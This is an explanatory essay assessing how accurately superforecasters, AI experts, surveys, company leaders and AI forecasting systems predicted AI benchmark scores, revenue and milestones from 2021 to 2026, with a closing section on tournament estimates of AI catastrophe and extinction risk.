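In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict scores on four benchmarks, standard tests of AI systems. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best system at the time solved about 7% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. They were close on a video-recognition test, and slightly too optimistic about how accurately image classifiers would label deliberately altered pictures.

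Forecasts were better in the 2023 round. Metaculus users and Steinhardt were well calibrated, but superforecasters again expected too little progress on MMLU. AI systems have since come close to perfect scores on MATH and MMLU, so these contests are now useful mainly as early evidence of a pattern.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other to change their forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

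| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How badly these results reflect on the two groups depends on how closely the four outcomes were linked. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on the same progress in language models. If the link was so strong that Olympiad gold guaranteed the other three, the chance would have been 2.3% by the superforecasters' figures and 8.6% by the experts'. Under that generous assumption, the experts may just have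 been unlucky, but bad luck is not a convincing explanation for the superforecasters' results.

Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

The clean-energy questions help explain how experts could do better than superforecasters on AI but not overall. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Experts expected more change than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on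 AI and less accurate on clean energy. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to a general belief in fast technological progress, and not only to knowledge of AI.

Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants could not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was probably enough to beat the no-change formula but not the trend formula.

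The Forecasting Research Institute has since used a trend line to forecast how well AI models will forecast. It runs ForecastBench, a benchmark on which AI models and people forecast the same kinds of event. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extends that trend in a straight line and estimates that models will match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

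Models probably reached parity a little earlier than the trend line projected, as the institute announced in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. One skilled forecaster had expected less of the models than the trend line projected. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close. The trend's success is only one result, and the forecast interval was wide enough to include a much later date.

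The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its newsletter and social media, to forecast how AI would develop during 2025. According to the research group Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in the field, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

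These people were therefore unusual, even among those who follow AI closely. Their median forecasts turned out as follows:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard maths problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
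| Cybench: problems from cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults to fix | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median respondent was almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too cautious about OSWorld and Cybench, and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey. Anyone who had seen that result had less far to extrapolate. On Metaculus, 22 forecasters were also close, arriving at 42.4% for the question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*

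The o3 model also raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%. The median respondent expected a further gain of about 16 points, but models gained only nine. Epoch AI finds this shortfall slightly puzzling. Faulty questions in the benchmark probably don't explain it, since different models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

The largest miss was on the companies' annualised revenue, which is what they would earn in a year at their current rate. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated it. The survey's starting figure was out of date because it relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew almost fivefold.

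The respondents' forecasts about risk had mixed results. At the time, OpenAI used its safety framework to rate how dangerous its models were in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance of the same for models' ability to act autonomously. The median forecast was only 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast. The Brier score for the other three is about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time, although three related questions are weak evidence about calibration.

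Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The second group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance, so a year of results gave little reason to prefer either group's view of the next decade.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Digest's respondents were self-selected. The Forecasting Research Institute more carefully selected its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It set up the panel in June 2025 and, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys it monthly. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people who work in the AI industry, and researchers at policy institutes.

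LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's second report, covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In the first three surveys, the four kinds of expert made similar forecasts. Experts and superforecasters also usually agreed, but when they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the questions and more on 21%.

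The institute initially misdescribed one of the panel's early results. It had outlined slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked experts what percentage of panel members would, in 2030, choose each one as the closest match to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms every human software engineer. The experts' answer for this scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as the chance that it would happen.

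The difference matters for calibration because predicting what share of the panel will choose the rapid scenario doesn't give a probability of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that the share will be 30% and someone who thinks 30% is only the best guess both answer "30%". A scenario can also be the closest of the three matches without coming true. After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute reworded the result as the share of the panel that the average expert expected to choose the scenario. In 2030 it will be possible to see how far off that share was, but not to score it as a probability.

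The benchmark questions are easier to interpret. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

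That jump came on a test of only 15 hard problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so a few problems can move the score a long way. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number that some AI could solve. Still, Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight of the 15, while the median expert's forecast for the whole of the following year amounted to about two.

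Panel members also seem to have expected slower growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. Todd reports that most thought it would reach about three hours by the end of 2026, but it had done so by April. The median expert forecast in the April and May survey was 3.4 hours, which implied hardly any growth in the rest of the year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, three hours in April would become 10 to 12 hours by December.

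By then, members of the panel had begun to revise their views. The Forecasting Research Institute twice asked them to rate AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is comparable to electricity and level 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average superforecaster moved from 7.50 in mid-2025 to 7.89 in spring 2026, and the average expert from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters thus closed about half of their gap with the experts in nine months. The public's ratings barely changed.

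### Eighteen months of forecasts compared

In October 2026, Todd compared several groups' expectations of AI progress with what had happened since early 2025. In this comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd also looked at *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent.

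The table includes some of the forecasts that Todd discusses, along with others from the panel and the scenario:

| Forecast | Group | Date of forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | Todd, as a panel member | 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems in 2026 | Median expert on the panel | November–December 2025 | At least 33% soon afterwards |
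| Yearly revenue of $38bn for the largest AI company in September 2026 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | About $65bn |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | 74.5% |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem in about 2054 | More than 1,000 AI researchers (median) | December 2024 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
| 60% chance that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, such a problem by 2040 | Median expert on the panel | August–September 2025 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |

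Todd had been more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the panel. But the AI Digest respondents, who made their forecasts before the panel existed, had predicted a higher score for a date a year earlier. They were less distinguished than the panel's experts and knew less about recent models, but their forecasts were much closer to the actual result. Expertise alone evidently did not determine who forecast this benchmark well.

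Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Some of these comparisons are biased towards showing that people were too cautious. Because the record score on a benchmark can only rise, a forecast for December 2026 could already have proved too low by September, but not yet too high. Todd forecast $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, and thinks this may turn out to be too optimistic. If it does, the error can be counted only after the year is over. Lehmann found a similar bias in questions that can resolve "yes" early.

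But it can't explain the whole pattern, because the AI Digest questions all had the same fixed date and respondents still underestimated revenue and two of the five benchmark scores. Most forecasters whom Todd cites expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. However, they correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment so far.

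### A famous problem in mathematics

The most striking miss was in mathematics. The researchers in the December 2024 survey, who had all published at leading AI conferences, gave a median of about 2054 for when AI would solve an unsolved problem as important as the Millennium Prize problems. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations that describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

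A median of 2054 means that the researchers thought the problem was as likely to be solved before that year as after it. Judging their calibration requires knowing what chance they gave of a solution in the next two years. If they had thought the chance was the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 would imply about a 4% chance by September 2026. On the same assumption, the panel's 60% chance by 2040 would imply about a 6% chance in the year after the survey. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

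Events with a 4–7% chance do happen, so this result alone doesn't prove that anyone was badly calibrated. It is stronger evidence when combined with the Olympiad gold medal and FrontierMath, where most forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred. But all three reflect progress in AI mathematics, so they shouldn't count as three independent errors.

Experts on the panel had also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

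Researchers' forecasts of broader capabilities have also changed a lot, though nobody can score them yet. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two large surveys a year apart. The date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Good forecasters change their minds when they learn something surprising, but a well-calibrated group should not be able to predict the direction of its next revision. A long run of revisions in one direction would therefore suggest that the group had been too slow to react.

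### Company leaders and the AI 2027 scenario

Company leaders are the main group that expected AI to advance faster than it did. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five by September 2026. It counted four as misses and one, the Olympiad gold medal, as a hit. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Elon Musk had expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expected AI to be writing 90% of code. The fourth was a much older prediction by a scientist, Geoffrey Hinton, that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

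The website's score of one in five looks much worse than Todd's verdict of "slightly too optimistic", partly because the website counts a prediction as a miss if the event comes even a month late, while Todd considers how late it came. Todd suggests that anyone who had allowed six to 18 months for what company leaders expected within six would have done fairly well. That may be useful for planning, but it doesn't mean the leaders are calibrated. They seldom attach probabilities to their dates, and the website picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably not typical.

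The many numbers in AI 2027 make it easier to check. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it as the most likely course of events, and later explained that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. They should therefore have expected progress to be a little slower than in the scenario, and most of the time it has been.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of real progress matched about eight months of the scenario. The figure depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over categories, which they preferred, gave 58–66%, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August they had more data,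 and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, but the results include clear failures. The scenario predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, by mid-2025, but they rose 2.5 points. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the scenario predicted for AI companies. Its annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The graph published with the scenario contained an error, so there are two curves against which to compare the length of coding tasks that AI could complete. Progress was on schedule by one curve and a third slower by the other.

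In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted, but nine months later they had changed their minds. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which put AI's effect on research speed five months ahead of the scenario.

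In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The estimate of the speed-up is rough. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure near the bottom of that range would have been much less surprising given the forecast. If the estimate is about right, forecasters who had been too optimistic about AI in 2025 underestimated its effect on research a year later.

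## Why skilled forecasters expected AI to move too slowly

People have proposed several reasons why good forecasters underestimated AI progress. They may have learned to bet on the status quo, known too little about the field, expected a burst of fast progress to fade, or assumed that test scores would rise in a straight line. Practice on trivia would do little to correct most of these problems, because it doesn't teach facts about AI or how to extend a trend. The forecasters may also have made no particular mistake and just been unlucky.

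### A habit of expecting little change

Superforecasters earned their title on questions where the status quo usually held, which may have taught them to doubt change. If that habit caused them to underestimate AI progress, they should have underestimated change in other fields too, but in the 2022 tournament they overestimated change in clean energy. They still expected less change than the experts did in both AI and clean energy, so they may have been somewhat sceptical of change in general, but not enough to make their forecasts too cautious in every field.

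Forecasters with good records also disagree about AI. Sempere points out that his own group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change from AI than the forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute picked for its existential risk survey. So forecasters who do well on short-term questions don't necessarily expect AI to move slowly, and what "good forecasters" seem to believe depends partly on which of them a researcher invites.

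People with no tournament record also expected AI to move too slowly. The AI researchers who thought AI would not solve a famous maths problem until about 2054 had not learned caution from forecasting topics like Greek politics. A preference for the status quo may help explain why superforecasters underestimated progress by more than experts did, but it can't explain why nearly everyone underestimated it.

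### Knowledge of the field

AI experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the breakthroughs that followed the 2022 tournament. One question, about the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024, came close to testing knowledge of the industry. The median superforecaster predicted $35 million and the median expert $65 million. By a rough estimate, OpenAI spent $60 million on GPT-4, released in March 2023.

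Knowing the field may also help forecasters learn from a surprise. By the second year of Steinhardt's contests, machine-learning researchers had adjusted to the faster pace but superforecasters had not, even though the first year's results were public. Metaculus users were also well calibrated in the second year, and many of them are not researchers, so following the field closely may be enough.

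Some forecasters explained their reasoning in the AI Digest survey, and a few of their mistakes were factual. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, some expected low scores on OSWorld, the test of simple computer tasks, because they thought a model would have to understand screenshots, but much of the test can be done without them. On Cybench, the cybersecurity test, some thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because those would suggest that their models were dangerous.

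Other respondents misjudged how much AI could help beginners. OpenAI's rating for biological and similar weapons would rise to "high" if a model either helped an expert develop a new kind of threat or gave meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that a new kind of threat was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they did not expect models to help beginners much, and GPT-5.2 seems to have met the second condition. Epoch AI mentions a study in which biology experts and superforecasters both greatly underestimated this kind of help, which suggests that subject expertise does little to prevent this mistake.

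Credentials in AI did not help much either, since the AI Digest respondents forecast FrontierMath more accurately than the more distinguished panel. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records of forecasting AI capabilities took graphs of exponential growth seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly forecast that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, and then agents, but its forecasts about politics and culture were mostly wrong.

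If Nardo is right, forecasters need only fairly narrow knowledge of which trends exist and how far to trust them. This is also another case of limited transfer, because Nardo warns that the same methods often don't apply to politics, or give the wrong answer there, and that politics will increasingly determine how AI develops.

### Expecting a fast trend to slow down

AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024. According to Todd, it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last or progress would return to its earlier pace. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so those forecasts were too low.

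Splitting the difference can be reasonable. Suppose a forecaster thinks a test score is equally likely to rise by 20 points or by 40. A forecast of 30 points has the lowest expected squared error, even though it will be off by 10 points either way. A well-calibrated forecaster would express this uncertainty by giving a range that includes both 20 and 40.

Three of Todd's five scored forecasts for the panel fell within the ranges he gave, and the other two were much too low. If these were 80% ranges and the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated person would miss at least two of the five about a quarter of the time. So Todd's record is compatible with good calibration, though he says he underestimated the chance that progress would speed up further.

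This explanation can't account for some forecasts, which were too low. For example, the panel's median forecast was that AI could complete software tasks 3.4 hours long by December 2026. Even if progress had slowed so much after April that the task length took a full year to double, it would have reached nearly five hours by then. Some panel members may not have known the latest figure.

Forecasters can also overreact to a surprise. The AI Digest survey was open when OpenAI announced o3 and its sudden jump on FrontierMath. The median forecast was around 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and around 10% above it among those who answered after. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, perhaps because these errors cancelled out.

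### Straight lines and log-odds

Todd also admits to misreading what a rise in a benchmark score means. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled the number of problems it can solve. A rise from 10% to 12% adds the same number of points but is a much smaller step.

Doubling can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%. Log-odds deal with this. The odds are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number. For a score s:

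log-odds = ln(s / (1 − s))

This is the same scale that Le used for market prices. It treats steps near the bottom and the top of a test as large even when they add few points:

| Rise in score | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 0.20 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 0.81 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 0.75 |

If a model's log-odds of solving a problem rise steadily, its score follows an S-shaped curve. The score rises slowly while the model can solve only the easiest problems, quickly in the middle of the range, and slowly again when only the hardest problems are left.

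The best score on FrontierMath was 2% in late 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Someone could have extended that trend to September 2026 in two ways:

- **In points.** The score rose by 38.7 points in about a year. At the same rate, it would rise by another 29 points in nine months, to about 70%.
- **In log-odds.** The log-odds rose from −3.89 to −0.38, a gain of about 3.52. Three-quarters of that is 2.64, which brings the log-odds to 2.26. Converting back with s = 1 / (1 + e^−2.26) gives about 91%.

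The actual score was 94%. The straight line was 24 points too low, and the line in log-odds was only three points too low.

This comparison makes log-odds look better than it should, because the scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a new version, released in June 2026, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The 40.7% score came from the old version and the 94% score from the corrected one. Of the 300 problems in the main part of the test, Epoch AI corrected 123 and removed five.

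Errors like these can lower scores. On one public problem, several models correctly solved the question as written, but the question was wrong. If no model ever got credit for a faulty problem, a score of 40.7% on the whole test would mean about 71% on the sound problems. That is the extreme case, and the true effect was probably smaller, but some of the rise to 94% may have come from better questions rather than better models.

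The earlier scores aren't strictly comparable either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the organisation used different code for its preliminary tests, and that in November 2025 it let models use ten times as much text to work out each answer. o3's high score came from a test OpenAI ran, possibly on a smaller set of problems, while Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%.

The choice of starting point matters even more. Someone who started from o3's 24% in December 2024, instead of the 2% from a few weeks earlier, would have forecast 53% for September 2026 with a straight line and 55% with log-odds, both far too low. The accurate forecast needed the right scale and starting point, and both were chosen partly with hindsight.

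On other questions, forecasters who assumed that progress follows an S-shaped curve made forecasts that were too high. Some AI Digest respondents argued that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, had reached the steep part of the curve and would soon be near the maximum. The Epoch AI analyst had expected FrontierMath scores to be clearly above 50% by the end of 2025, and thought that even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast.

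Extrapolating in log-odds is still the better default for a score that starts near zero, since a straight line eventually exceeds 100%. But many forecasters would have done better by extrapolating the trend with either method. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend and said only that the test looked hard. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend.

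### The case that nothing went wrong

Alexander reports that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. One argument for this view is that the answers to AI questions depend on the same thing, the pace of research, so forecasters who misjudge that pace have made one error rather than dozens.

A simple model shows how bad this can make a good forecaster look. Suppose there is an 80% chance that progress over the next few years will be slow, with one of 20 milestones reached, and a 20% chance that it will be fast, with 16 reached. Each milestone then has a 20% chance overall, so a well-informed forecaster says 20% for all of them.

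| Pace of progress | Chance | Milestones reached | Forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 80% | 1 of 20 | 0.07 |
| Fast | 20% | 16 of 20 | 0.52 |

Over many such periods, 20% of the milestones would be reached, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. But in any single period the forecasts look wrong. In one period out of five, the forecaster appears to have hugely underestimated progress and scores about twice as badly as someone who said 50% every time.

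Even the most optimistic forecasters can all be surprised by the same thing. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. He and his colleagues define this roughly as AI that a company would keep over all its human researchers, even if those humans were the best in the world. In November, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that it would probably arrive in 2027, because of a single METR estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That estimate was rough, so they may have overreacted, as people did to o3.

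The ranges in the AI Digest survey also support the view that nothing special went wrong. Respondents could give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across the seven questions for which Epoch AI reports results, about 77% of 906 ranges contained the answer, which is excellent by the standards of the trivia experiments. The share was 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 58% for revenue. But the ranges cover only seven outcomes, and giving one was optional, so people who were comfortable with probabilities may have been more likely to do it.

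The forecasters' miss on the Millennium Prize problems isn't conclusive either, although Alexander says that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year.

Bad luck and bias should look different over several years. A calibrated forecaster may fail to foresee a change of pace, but should give the new pace more probability once results show it. Some later forecasts should then be too high and others too low. A biased forecaster will keep missing in the same direction, even after seeing the results.

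By this test, the shared-cause argument works better for AI researchers than for superforecasters. Researchers had adjusted by the second year of Steinhardt's contests. Superforecasters again expected too little progress that year, and those on the panel did so in 2025 and 2026. Counting the first contest, forecasts by skilled generalists were mostly too low in three periods. A group equally likely to err in either direction would produce three such results in a row about one time in eight, so the direction of the errors proves little by itself. Some of the errors were large enough to make luck less plausible, but the forecasters were not the same people each time.

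Researchers could get more evidence without waiting years by asking forecasters how they would change their other forecasts if one milestone came early. Someone who understands the shared cause should raise many of them, while someone who treats each milestone as a separate question will hardly change the rest.

### AI forecasting systems as a second test

Researchers can also study transfer using forecasting systems built on language models. Like superforecasters, these systems do well on general questions, and researchers can test them on as many unfamiliar questions as they like.

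The leading system on ForecastBench in July 2026 came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and discards anything old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

ForecastBench's "dataset" questions are generated by software from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and its "market" questions come from forecasting sites. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that Cassi's system had overtaken the median superforecaster on market questions, though the difference could be due to chance. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

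Results from Metaculus support the same conclusion. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that were later scored. *FutureEval Spring Results* compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, which could easily be luck. A year earlier they had led by 20 points.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes how much ForecastBench proves. It argues that many market questions are easy to answer from a database, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. It also argues that models may simply copy the market prices they are given, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but *The copier line*, an independent analysis of the benchmark's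 scores, supports the objection about copying. It found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it.

A system that stays close to the market price can be about as accurate as the market without any skill of its own. It may be much less useful on a question with no market. But copying can't explain all of the systems' success, because they also do well on dataset questions, which have no price to copy. They do well there because they are good at research. De Neufville, who works with a company that makes such a system, says it can do in half an hour what would take him a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It can therefore base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies.

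That skill did not fully carry over to conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these around late 2025, and Alexander reports that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The systems seemed not to fully understand what a conditional was. Experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement and think the systems are still behind the best superforecasters.

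Causal questions are harder still. Even if a crash is more likely when the Democrats win, a weak economy might cause both. Nobody can rerun an election, so the institute is testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play on many times to see the effect.

### Calibration trained into language models

Developers can correct a bot's probabilities after it makes them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of 11 analyses, finds this recalibration worthwhile, along with averaging several forecasts and capping extreme ones. But a correction learned from ordinary questions may be wrong for questions about AI, just as a person's learned caution may be.

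Researchers can also train a model to state better probabilities in the first place. In 2022 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state how confident it was in its answers to addition and subtraction problems. It remained moderately well calibrated on other kinds of arithmetic. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score. Calibration improved even on subjects not in the training data, whereas rewarding only correct answers made it worse.

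These results are more encouraging than most results for people, perhaps because a model can practise on far more questions than a trainee can. But the questions had known answers, so calibration learned on arithmetic may not transfer to forecasts about 2030.

Like people, the forecasting systems underestimated AI progress. Missing facts are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a system can read most of what is publicly known about AI in half an hour, which a busy superforecaster may not have time to do. Relying on past frequencies is a more plausible cause, since these systems do that best and it served superforecasters well in politics. However, the systems learned from text written by people and often look up people's forecasts, so they may have absorbed the human error. Their agreement with superforecasters about AI is therefore not independent evidence that superforecasters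 are right.

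## Forecasts of catastrophe from AI

People who misjudge how fast AI will advance usually find out within a year or two and can adjust their next forecast. They can't correct their forecasts of AI catastrophe this way, because they have no past cases to learn from and will see at most one outcome, which they may not survive.

The probabilities are also much smaller than those forecasters practise on in trivia courses or IARPA's tournaments. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) accept that there are sound statistical reasons to expect superforecasting methods to help less as events become rarer, until they hardly help at all, but add that nobody knows how rare events must be for that to happen. This is a concession, since Tetlock and Mellers led the Good Judgment Project and have an interest in its methods.

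### Estimates from the 2022 tournament

The best-known estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters did poorly on questions about AI benchmarks. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe here means AI causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

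| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because the superforecasters gave survival a 99.62% chance and the experts gave it 97%. Someone who now thinks the two estimates are equally likely to be correct should then raise their confidence in the superforecasters' estimate from 50% to 50.7%.

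The experts were not a random sample of AI researchers. About 42% of the tournament's experts across all subjects had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. People who already worried about extinction may also have been more willing to spend months forecasting it.

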